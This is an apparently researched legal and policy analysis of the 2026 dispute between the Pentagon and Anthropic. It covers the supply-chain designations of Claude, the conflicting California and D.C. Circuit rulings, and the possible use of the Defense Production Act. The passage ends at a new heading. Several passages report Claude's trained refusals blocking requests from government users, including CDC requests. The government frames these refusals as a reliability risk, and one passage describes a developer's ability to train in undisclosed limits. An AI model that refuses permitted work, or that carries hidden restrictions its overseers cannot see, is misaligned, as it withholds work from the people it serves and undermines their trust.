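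The public evidence suggests that outdated information was at least part of the cause. It does not establish whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, ranked it highly, or had no part in choosing it. It also does not show how long the officers who approved the strike spent reviewing it. Blaming people instead of AI assumes that only one of them can have failed. Software can work as its maker intended and still present an old record so convincingly, or so quickly, that nobody checks it.

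On March 10 a White House spokesperson promised that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. In July AP (2026) found that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings, and Newsweek reported that the findings were still unpublished on November 26. The Senate Armed Services Committee has voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation, but the limit is so far only a provision in a bill.

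### Does existing law already bind commanders?

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This rule is good but incomplete. It applies to every new tool without waiting for Congress, and it prevents officers from escaping responsibility by blaming the software. The government also argued, in a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian deaths. If so, a rule that delayed all such software could also lead to deaths.

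The rule is harder to apply to a case like Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The military could reply that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If the analyst's note was in a system that the targeting officers could not search, the military as an institution had the warning, but the people who approved the strike may not have. The central legal question would then be whether the note was "reasonably available", and a duty that falls on individual commanders doesn't fit that question well. The directive's requirement that staff be able to audit a weapon's data sources comes closer to addressing the problem, but it probably does not apply to Maven.

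Enforcement is the other weakness. Military courts can punish negligence, but commanders and military lawyers decide whether to bring a case. Civilians abroad have almost no way to sue. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to judge claims over the 1998 bombing of a Sudanese medicine factory because it considered the decision to attack a political question. Compliance therefore depends heavily on how seriously the military takes its own investigations and precautions. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that in September the United States sent no delegation to a NATO-hosted meeting of a group it had co-founded on protecting civilians in war.

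## Can the Pentagon exclude an AI company under its own supply-chain statute?

Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which Congress wrote to stop sabotage, the secretary of defense can exclude a supplier from national security systems as a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon invoked this power against Anthropic in response to the company's refusal to drop two contract terms, one of which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare. In August 2026 Rita Lin, the federal judge who heard Anthropic's case in California, held that Secretary Hegseth had used the statute unlawfully. On her reading, the Pentagon can exclude an AI company under section 3252 if it has specific grounds to fear covert tampering, but not because the company insists on a contract term and defends it in public.

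### From negotiation to ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025 with talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

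Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also argued that giving up the two limits would erode its founding purpose. The Pentagon could have tested the claims about reliability but not this moral position, which later became the government lawyers' main worry. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

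The disagreement became public in January. Hegseth ordered that all AI contracts include the any-lawful-use clause, and Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei made his case again in a New York Times interview on February 12.

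The two sides met on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not say Claude was unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or might instead compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act.

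Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He also wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### Two posts and two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social. He directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

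A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Neither man cited any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*).

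Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on the AI service it runs for other agencies. Internal State Department messages told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub[contractor]".

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday, March 2. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company under both section 3252 and section 4713, a separate power available to agency heads across government. Anthropic received a letter on March 4 informing it of the section 3252 designation, but did not see Michael's reasons until after it had sued. In its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) said that a determination dated March 3 reached it on March 19.

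On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here." The next day the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in California and one in Washington, because Congress had assigned challenges under section 4713 to the Washington court. By then, more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted the company about the risks of dealing with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they remained in force, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients.

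Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026). Michael called her order a "disgrace" and said it would disrupt Hegseth's ability to choose the military's partners, but it left the department free to change suppliers and mostly protected Anthropic's other business. The department kept changing suppliers, and a government lawyer said at a July 30 hearing that it would finish winding down its use of Anthropic's products by September 30, according to Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

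### What section 3252 allows

Congress passed the provision in 2010 as part of the defence act for fiscal 2011. The Senate Armed Services Committee worried that, because the Pentagon now bought its technology from a global industry, a supplier could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into a military network.

The definition of a supply-chain risk reflects that fear. It covers the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a covered system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise undermine it, in order to spy on it or to deny, disrupt or degrade its use. The statute does not define "adversary", but Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that, alongside verbs like these, the word must mean someone with hostile intent. They also argue that "deny" and "disrupt" describe the result of a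 hostile act, not a separate risk. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". "Other hostile elements" could include an American company, and Lin did not hold that American companies are exempt.

Covered systems are national security systems. The secretary can protect them by keeping a source out of a competition, rejecting it on an evaluation factor related to supply-chain risk, or directing a contractor not to use it as a subcontractor on a covered system. The power also covers information technology that the department buys to include in such a system, but not equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally.

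The secretary must complete several steps before excluding a company. The table compares these steps with the Pentagon's actions in March, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described them.

| Requirement | Source | What the Pentagon did |
|---|---|---|
| Consult procurement or other relevant officials | Statute | The acquisition under secretary and the chief information officer said they had consulted them, and recommended the designation |
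| Obtain a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence | Pentagon regulation | Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it |
| Find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply-chain risk | Statute | Hegseth signed the finding, relying on Michael's memo |
| Find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Statute | Hegseth stated this without naming any measure he had considered |
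| Notify congressional committees, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | Statute | Hegseth sent six identical letters with no such discussion |

Under section 3252, these steps replace the notice and hearing a company would get in an ordinary debarment. The statute also restricts judicial review if the secretary limits disclosure of his reasons on security grounds. Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted in March that this restriction would not save the designation, partly because Hegseth had already broadcast his reasons. The government later filed its entire record on the public docket.

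Section 3252 does not let the secretary of defense exclude a company from other agencies' contracts, and it does not cover a contractor's unrelated business. Hegseth ignored both limits in his post. Taken literally, the post would have stopped Amazon and Google, both Pentagon contractors, from selling Anthropic the cloud computing it runs on. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that Congress had to pass a statute to impose comparable restrictions on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

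Government lawyers conceded in court that Hegseth had no authority to order this boycott. They asked Lin to assume he could not have meant it, yet refused to agree to an injunction against it. She read the post literally. A contractor that ignored it would have risked losing future work, since the Pentagon could enforce the order by quietly choosing other firms.

### How Lin ruled on each claim

To win its First Amendment retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government did not contest deterrence. On motive, Lin relied on the two posts and on Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

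The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. It argued that the company's refusal to sign would have led to the same assessment. Lin disagreed, because the department had worked with both restrictions for two years, had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance in that time, and had not raised a supply-chain concern until the dispute reached the press.

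This is probably the most contestable part of the ruling. Hegseth's ultimatum demanded that Anthropic sign, not that it stay silent, so its refusal must have been at least a major cause. Lin answered that signing would not have saved Anthropic, because the government had told her it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. Hegseth had told the company something different in February, but that inconsistency also damages the government's case. Signing a contract would not make a saboteur any safer, yet Hegseth was apparently willing to drop the matter if Anthropic signed. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, similarly argued at the hearing Parloff covered that a real saboteur would promise anything and then go ahead with the sabotage.

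The parties also argued over which First Amendment test applied. The Supreme Court's *Pickering* decision gives the government more leeway to restrict its employees' speech, and later decisions extended this to contractors. The Justice Department said the government had acted only as a customer. Lin held that the more lenient test did not apply, because an ordinary customer cannot order a government-wide ban or a boycott by third parties, and that Anthropic would have won under it anyway. She had asked the government's lawyer, James Harlow, whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no.

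**Due process.** A company has a right to be considered for government contracts, though not to receive one. Lin held that the government had to give Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before publicly labelling the company a danger and taking away that right. She relied heavily on *Hesai*, a decision the federal appeals court in Washington issued nine days earlier about the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies".

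The government can skip advance notice in an emergency, for instance if a terrorist group might move its money before a freeze. Lin found no emergency here, because the department decided when a new Claude model went onto its systems. With notice, Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to a model after delivery, which would have corrected the main error in Michael's memo before Hegseth relied on it.

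Lin limited this holding by accepting that the Pentagon could often use section 3252 without prior notice, because many targets will be foreign entities with no due process rights and some cases will be urgent. But an American AI company with substantial federal business can expect notice unless the government shows why it cannot wait.

**Exceeding statutory authority.** Lin found that the boycott had no legal basis and that the designation did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as covering covert acts and hacks, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She reasoned that if a secretary could designate any supplier he found too difficult to trust, Congress's limits on the power would mean nothing.

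The department also conceded that it had made procedural errors but called them harmless. Lin did not accept this. The person who assessed the risk was also negotiating the contract, and Lin could not presume that an independent assessment, or a proper explanation to Congress, would have made no difference.

**Arbitrary action.** Courts usually defer to an agency's judgement, but not if its stated reason is a pretext. Michael completed his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result. The explanation changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but his second declaration a week later discussed only the risk from future updates. Lin also thought Michael's "very close" email of March 4 was hard to square with a memo from two days earlier that called the company an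 unacceptable threat.

A separate statute, 5 U.S.C. 558(b), prohibits agencies from issuing orders or imposing sanctions that the law does not authorise. Judge Lin ruled on this claim against the Pentagon and eight other agencies that had cut Anthropic off, including the Treasury and the State Department. Five more agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on the claim because the evidence did not show they had made a final decision.

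**Separation of powers.** Anthropic completely lost one claim, that Trump had no power under any statute or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its technology. Lin found that the company had cited procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded whatever background constitutional authority he has. A future president who ordered agencies to drop an AI supplier, gave the supplier notice and avoided any mention of its opinions might well defeat a similar challenge, unless the company made a better argument from the procurement statutes.

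Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's directive and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the measures. The government had asked her to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction while leaving it in force. She refused because the errors went beyond procedure. She also refused to delay the injunction for seven days, because the government had complied with the temporary one for five months without showing any harm.

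### The case for the Pentagon

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, responded to the ruling the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A supplier that can withhold a critical technology, change it or attach conditions to it makes operations less certain, even if it never intends sabotage. Thayer thinks that responsibility should rest with officials who answer to voters rather than companies that answer to investors.

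Endrias and Rozenshtein, who thought the designation plainly unlawful, accept part of this argument. They write that a supplier with the authority to restrict uses during an operation is a "single point of failure".

Harlow also argued at the July hearing that the army can take a rifle apart to check that the manufacturer built it to specification, but nobody can check a frontier model that way. The developer knows more about the model than the Pentagon does. The Pentagon also needs each new version to keep up, and the developer could add an undisclosed guardrail to any of them. On this view, the Pentagon has to trust the developer with every new version, so evidence about the developer's attitude is relevant, whereas it would not be for a rifle maker. Harlow argued that Anthropic's "corporate moral judgment" might end up in a future model.

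This is a serious argument, and it does not depend on Michael's mistaken belief that Anthropic could access a deployed model. Courts are also poorly placed to predict how an opaque system will behave in a war. Even so, the Pentagon had to link the general risk to Anthropic, and its evidence for that link was thin.

Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to the December 4 meeting where, by his account, the company's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought anything beyond its usage policy. Michael's complaint seems stronger than she allowed, because an exception that depends on a phone call is useless to a crew with seconds to respond to a missile. But his complaint concerns a proposed contract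 term, which the Pentagon could reject and did. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing it.

Michael also objected that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation. The objection turned out to rest on a remark by one unnamed executive to a software vendor. Harlow said that the executive had asked whether the use was proper, and that the details were too sensitive for the public record. The government identified no step Anthropic took to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. A commander could reasonably find the executive's question alarming, but asking it falls far short of sabotage.

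Harlow's other example was the commercial model's refusals of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nobody there seems to have thought the refusals were malicious. The Pentagon had also begun auditing its existing Anthropic software for signs of tampering, and it did not claim to have found any.

Lin gave some weight to the government's later dealings with Anthropic over Mythos, a new model the company offered in April for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. These dealings are weaker evidence of pretext than Michael's March email, because they came weeks after the designation and an agency might want Anthropic's help in finding software flaws without wanting its model in military planning.

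One of the government's better arguments, which received little attention, was that ordinary procurement powers would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Claude had reached classified networks partly through Palantir. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this in his memo, and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with companies that the government has suspended or debarred. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which some versions of Claude may be, and the government would first need grounds for a suspension or debarment. There may therefore be a gap in the ordinary powers, but the department could probably have closed it by banning Claude in its contracts for particular systems, which is the kind of less intrusive measure that Hegseth was supposed to consider.

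Thayer's concern about reliability seems reasonable, but section 3252 is a poor fit for it. The risk he describes can exist without any intent to sabotage, while Congress limited the power to the risk that an adversary might subvert a system. The Pentagon can deal with an unreliable supplier by negotiating better terms or buying elsewhere, and NSPM-11 now directs agencies to secure control of fielded systems through contract clauses or other means.

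### The state of the appeal

The government appealed Lin's temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on April 2, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court had ruled on section 4713. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal the final ruling as well. The usual 60-day deadline would have passed in late October, but as of early December there appears to be no public report of an appeal.

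The Washington court upheld the section 4713 designation on September 25, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's California order was still in force that day, according to 杨's *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*. Both rulings can stand because they involve different statutes. CCIA, a technology trade association, explains in its critical analysis *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Washington majority did not require a bad motive under section 4713. The Pentagon can therefore exclude Anthropic from the systems that designation covers, despite losing in California, but Lin's ruling still protects the company against the boycott and the government-wide ban.

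The judge's constitutional holdings are more vulnerable on appeal. The Washington court found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit on his authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and the Ninth Circuit would have to consider that decision if the government pursued an appeal. Her ruling against the boycott is the most secure, because the government has conceded that no statute authorised the boycott.

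## How far do courts review exclusions under the government-wide statute?

Judge Lin could not rule on the second designation that Hegseth signed on March 3. He made it under 41 U.S.C. 4713, which the head of any federal agency can use, and Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit to review exclusions under that section. On September 25, 2026, that court upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The judges considered all of Anthropic's challenges, including the constitutional ones. But the majority read the statute so broadly, and deferred so heavily to Hegseth on the facts, that an AI company has little prospect of winning a similar case unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns the decision.

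### What the 2018 act allows

Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also created an interagency council that can recommend exclusion orders. The secretary of homeland security, the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence can impose those orders on the parts of the government they cover. Under section 4713, an agency head can act without the council, but only for that agency's own purchases. Hegseth took this route, so his determination binds the Pentagon but not, for example, the Treasury. In the spring, the law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* that the government had issued no exclusion order against Anthropic under the act.

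Section 4713 allows an agency head to bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer first make a joint recommendation. The agency must then notify the supplier and give it 30 days to respond. After that, the agency head must find in writing that national security makes the exclusion necessary and that no milder step would reasonably reduce the risk.

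According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, an agency head may "temporarily delay" the notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The agency must still give the supplier notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable afterwards.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
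| Procedure | Written findings and notice to Congress; the statute gives the company no hearing | Similar findings and notice to Congress, plus notice to the company and a chance to respond, which an agency can delay in an emergency |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology more generally, at any agency; each determination covers one agency |
| Court | Federal district courts, with limits on review if the Pentagon restricts disclosure | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days of notification |

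Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the 2018 act as rarely used, so the judges presumably had few earlier decisions to guide them.

### The refused stay and the May argument

Two days after suing, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the exclusion until the case was over. It cited the contracts it stood to lose and pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for months while forbidding contractors to use it. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused the request on April 8. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Lin had blocked the other designation 13 days earlier, as Lee, Ramsden and colleagues (2026) note in *Two Courts, Two Postures*.

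The stay decision did not settle the case, which the judges agreed to hear quickly. But their order already described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the exclusion, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The company's free-speech claim later failed for the same reason.

At the argument on May 19, Katsas suggested setting aside the theory that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. He said the Pentagon would still have a concern because "[t]he model is unpredictable". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) points out that AI models in general are unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that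 the Pentagon could simply decline to buy a model that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Hegseth formally rejected Anthropic's objections on June 3, two weeks after the argument. The company then filed a second petition in case it needed to challenge that decision separately, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. The court combined the two cases.

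### A security risk without a bad motive

Anthropic mainly argued that Congress had aimed the 2018 act at hostile states and other bad actors. The statute covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. The company interpreted "manipulate" in light of the hostile acts listed before it.

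Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, read "manipulate" and "deny" in a neutral sense. CCIA reports that the majority defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires ill will or secrecy. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the news site Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

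The majority then found that Anthropic has considerable control over its models through the way it builds them. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of general principles. The judges noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that the company shapes each new version through training.

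This reasoning does not depend on the mistake in Emil Michael's memo about access to delivered models, and it accurately describes how developers update models. But nothing in Claude Gov enforced the two disputed prohibitions, and the refusals the government cited in California came from the commercial model. The majority therefore had to infer, from Anthropic's general ability to train restrictions into a model, that the company might use a future version to impose these two limits on the military.

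The D.C. Circuit majority found support for that inference in the dispute over an overseas military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic put in the record, the operation was the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the company raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, while Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. In the California case, the government had identified no step the company took to interfere. The D.C. Circuit majority considered it enough that the episode left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

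### How much the judges deferred

The two courts treated similar evidence very differently, partly because the D.C. Circuit deferred more to Hegseth's judgement. CCIA quotes the majority as calling for "more deference" on questions that involve "assessments of national security". The judges considered weighing the risks of a new technology part of the secretary's job.

Courts have good reason to defer on such questions because they know less than the Pentagon about what a commander needs from software. They generally do not defer on what a statute means, especially since the Supreme Court told them in *Loper Bright* (2024) to decide that for themselves. Katsas did interpret the text himself, but his reading made the later deference much more important. If a supply-chain risk means sabotage, the government needs some evidence that a supplier might commit it. If it means a supplier's control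 over its own product, an AI company's published description of its training supplies much of the evidence.

The requirement to consider less intrusive measures also became easier to satisfy. Lin had objected under section 3252 that Hegseth named no alternative he had considered. The D.C. Circuit accepted that he could make "a clean break" instead of "courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude. This makes practical sense for a model that reaches the Pentagon inside other companies' products. But an agency could give the same reason for excluding almost any widely used software, so the requirement will rarely prevent an exclusion if inconvenience is enough to satisfy it.

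Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon had skipped the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. The urgency was open to question, since the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude and was still negotiating with Anthropic on March 4. The majority held that any error was harmless because the Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had rejected the response on June 3. Since Anthropic had already lost that challenge, the majority reasoned, it "can no longer show prejudice" from being unable to bring one earlier.

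That is weak protection. Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of betrayal before making any formal finding, and he reconsidered the exclusion while defending it in court. An agency that skips the notice can apparently repair the mistake months later by hearing the company's objections and rejecting them. An earlier hearing might not have changed Hegseth's mind either, but Congress presumably required one because an official who has not yet announced a decision is easier to persuade.

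### The constitutional claims

The majority rejected the due process claim for a related reason, holding that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and could therefore give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond after the exclusion. Lin had found no emergency, because the Pentagon controlled when a new version of Claude went onto its systems. The D.C. Circuit's concern about future versions does not really answer her point, since the Pentagon could have declined to install one while it considered Anthropic's response.

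The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. It held that the Pentagon had acted on a "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". Hegseth's ultimatum supports this finding, but the finding is harder to reconcile with Michael's memo, which included the company's statements to the press as part of the risk.

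### Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed with the majority's reading of the statute. She concluded that "manipulate" takes its meaning from nearby terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so the act covers intentionally subversive conduct carried out by deception. She thought Congress did not mean it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce such restrictions poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

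The statute's text supports arguments on both sides. Congress wrote "maliciously" next to only one of the listed acts, which suggests that the others do not all require malice. In 2018 it also wrote "any person", where the older Pentagon statute referred to an "adversary". That change broadens who can pose a risk, but it does not show that honest conduct counts. Congress may have chosen "any person" to cover people who are not foreign adversaries, such as a disgruntled American employee who plants malicious code.

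The stronger argument for Henderson's position is that the neutral definition describes ordinary business, so it does little to identify a security risk. Every software maker arranges and controls the design of its product, and most decline to allow some uses of it. Frazier (2026) adds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind conflict with that reading. Such statements do not bind a court, but they are useful evidence when a word has both an innocent and a sinister meaning.

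### The request for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped a notice Congress required, and that the panel's decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings.

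A conflict with Lin's decision is unlikely to matter much by itself, because an appeals court does not have to follow a district court in another state. A conflict with the D.C. Circuit's own precedents would matter more. Rehearing by the full court requires a majority of its active judges and is rare. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) nevertheless thinks rehearing is likely here, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a limited basis for a forecast, though Henderson's dissent gives the other judges a developed alternative.

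As of early December, the court does not appear to have announced a decision on the petition. Even if the full court agrees to hear the case, the exclusion will probably stay in force unless the judges also suspend it. If the court refuses to hear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

Congress sent every petition to the D.C. Circuit, so the majority's reading applies to exclusions by any agency, wherever the supplier is based. Suppliers can't seek a different reading from another appeals court, as they could in most areas of law.

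### Why one designation stands without the other

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which has a narrower definition than section 4713. That difference explains how the same conduct could fall under section 4713 but not section 3252. Lin had no power to review the section 4713 exclusion.

It does not explain the constitutional disagreement. Lin upheld Anthropic's free-speech and due process claims, and the D.C. Circuit rejected both in the same dispute. They disagreed partly because Lin was also reviewing Hegseth's attempted boycott and Trump's order to every agency, which are hard to present as ordinary buying decisions. She also focused on Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon in the press, whereas the D.C. Circuit's conclusion referred to the company's support for regulating AI. Each judgment governs only the actions its court reviewed,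 so both can remain in force despite their conflicting reasoning.

Section 4713 covers more of the Pentagon's technology than section 3252 does, so Anthropic's victory in California restored little military work. Other agencies may buy Claude, but their heads could also exclude it under section 4713 if they could make the required national security findings, and they could rely on the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

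Contractors have to separate their military work from their other work. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained in April that contractors may do business with both Anthropic and the military, but may not use Anthropic's products in Pentagon work on covered systems. An aircraft maker could presumably use Claude to plan its airline deliveries but not to write software for a fighter. The separation is harder when the same engineers do both kinds of work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely. If many stop, Anthropic will lose some of the business that Lin's ruling protects, even if no official orders a boycott.

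### Could the Pentagon exclude other suppliers on the same reasoning?

Henderson expected the problem to spread, writing that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". On the definition alone, she seems to be right about frontier AI, because all the main developers train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI also runs its own safety software around its classified deployment, which gives it more continuing control over the product than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

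The government could reply that no company has a right to sell to the military, and that the Pentagon cannot wait for proof of bad faith before it stops relying on a model it does not trust. That is a good reason to change suppliers but a weaker one for a formal finding of risk, which can frighten off customers who have nothing to do with the Pentagon. Section 4713's main practical advantage is that it also removes the supplier from subcontracts, which the department might otherwise have to address one by one.

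A future supplier could try to distinguish its case. The majority relied on the contract terms, and also on actual refusals and a dispute during a military operation. A company whose limits had never interfered with anyone's work could argue that excluding it is not "necessary". A company that gave the Pentagon a model it could retrain would have a stronger argument, because the government would not depend on the company's next version. But the court would probably defer to the agency on necessity again in either case.

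Proof that officials excluded a supplier for its opinions would also still matter, since the majority accepted that such opinions are protected. But an official who wants to punish a critic can demand a contract term that the critic has already publicly rejected, then cite the refusal as the reason for the exclusion. Lin examined how the official explanation developed and whether it fitted the government's conduct, which is a better way to detect this than the D.C. Circuit's approach.

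CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court and represents technology companies with an interest in the outcome, warns that the decision creates uncertainty for any commercial firm that works with the military. The decision also gives companies an incentive to hide their limits. A supplier that writes its limits into a contract gives the Pentagon evidence for excluding it, while one that trains similar limits into its model without disclosing them avoids that risk until someone finds them in testing. Yet hidden restrictions are much closer to what Congress was worried about.

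## Can the government compel an AI company to supply or change a model?

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president prioritise and direct private production for national defence, probably allows the government to compel a company to supply a frontier model it already sells. It is a close question whether the government could also demand the model without the company's usage policy. An order to retrain a model to refuse fewer requests would be harder to defend. No court has decided any of this, because Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026 but did not use it.

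### What the act allows

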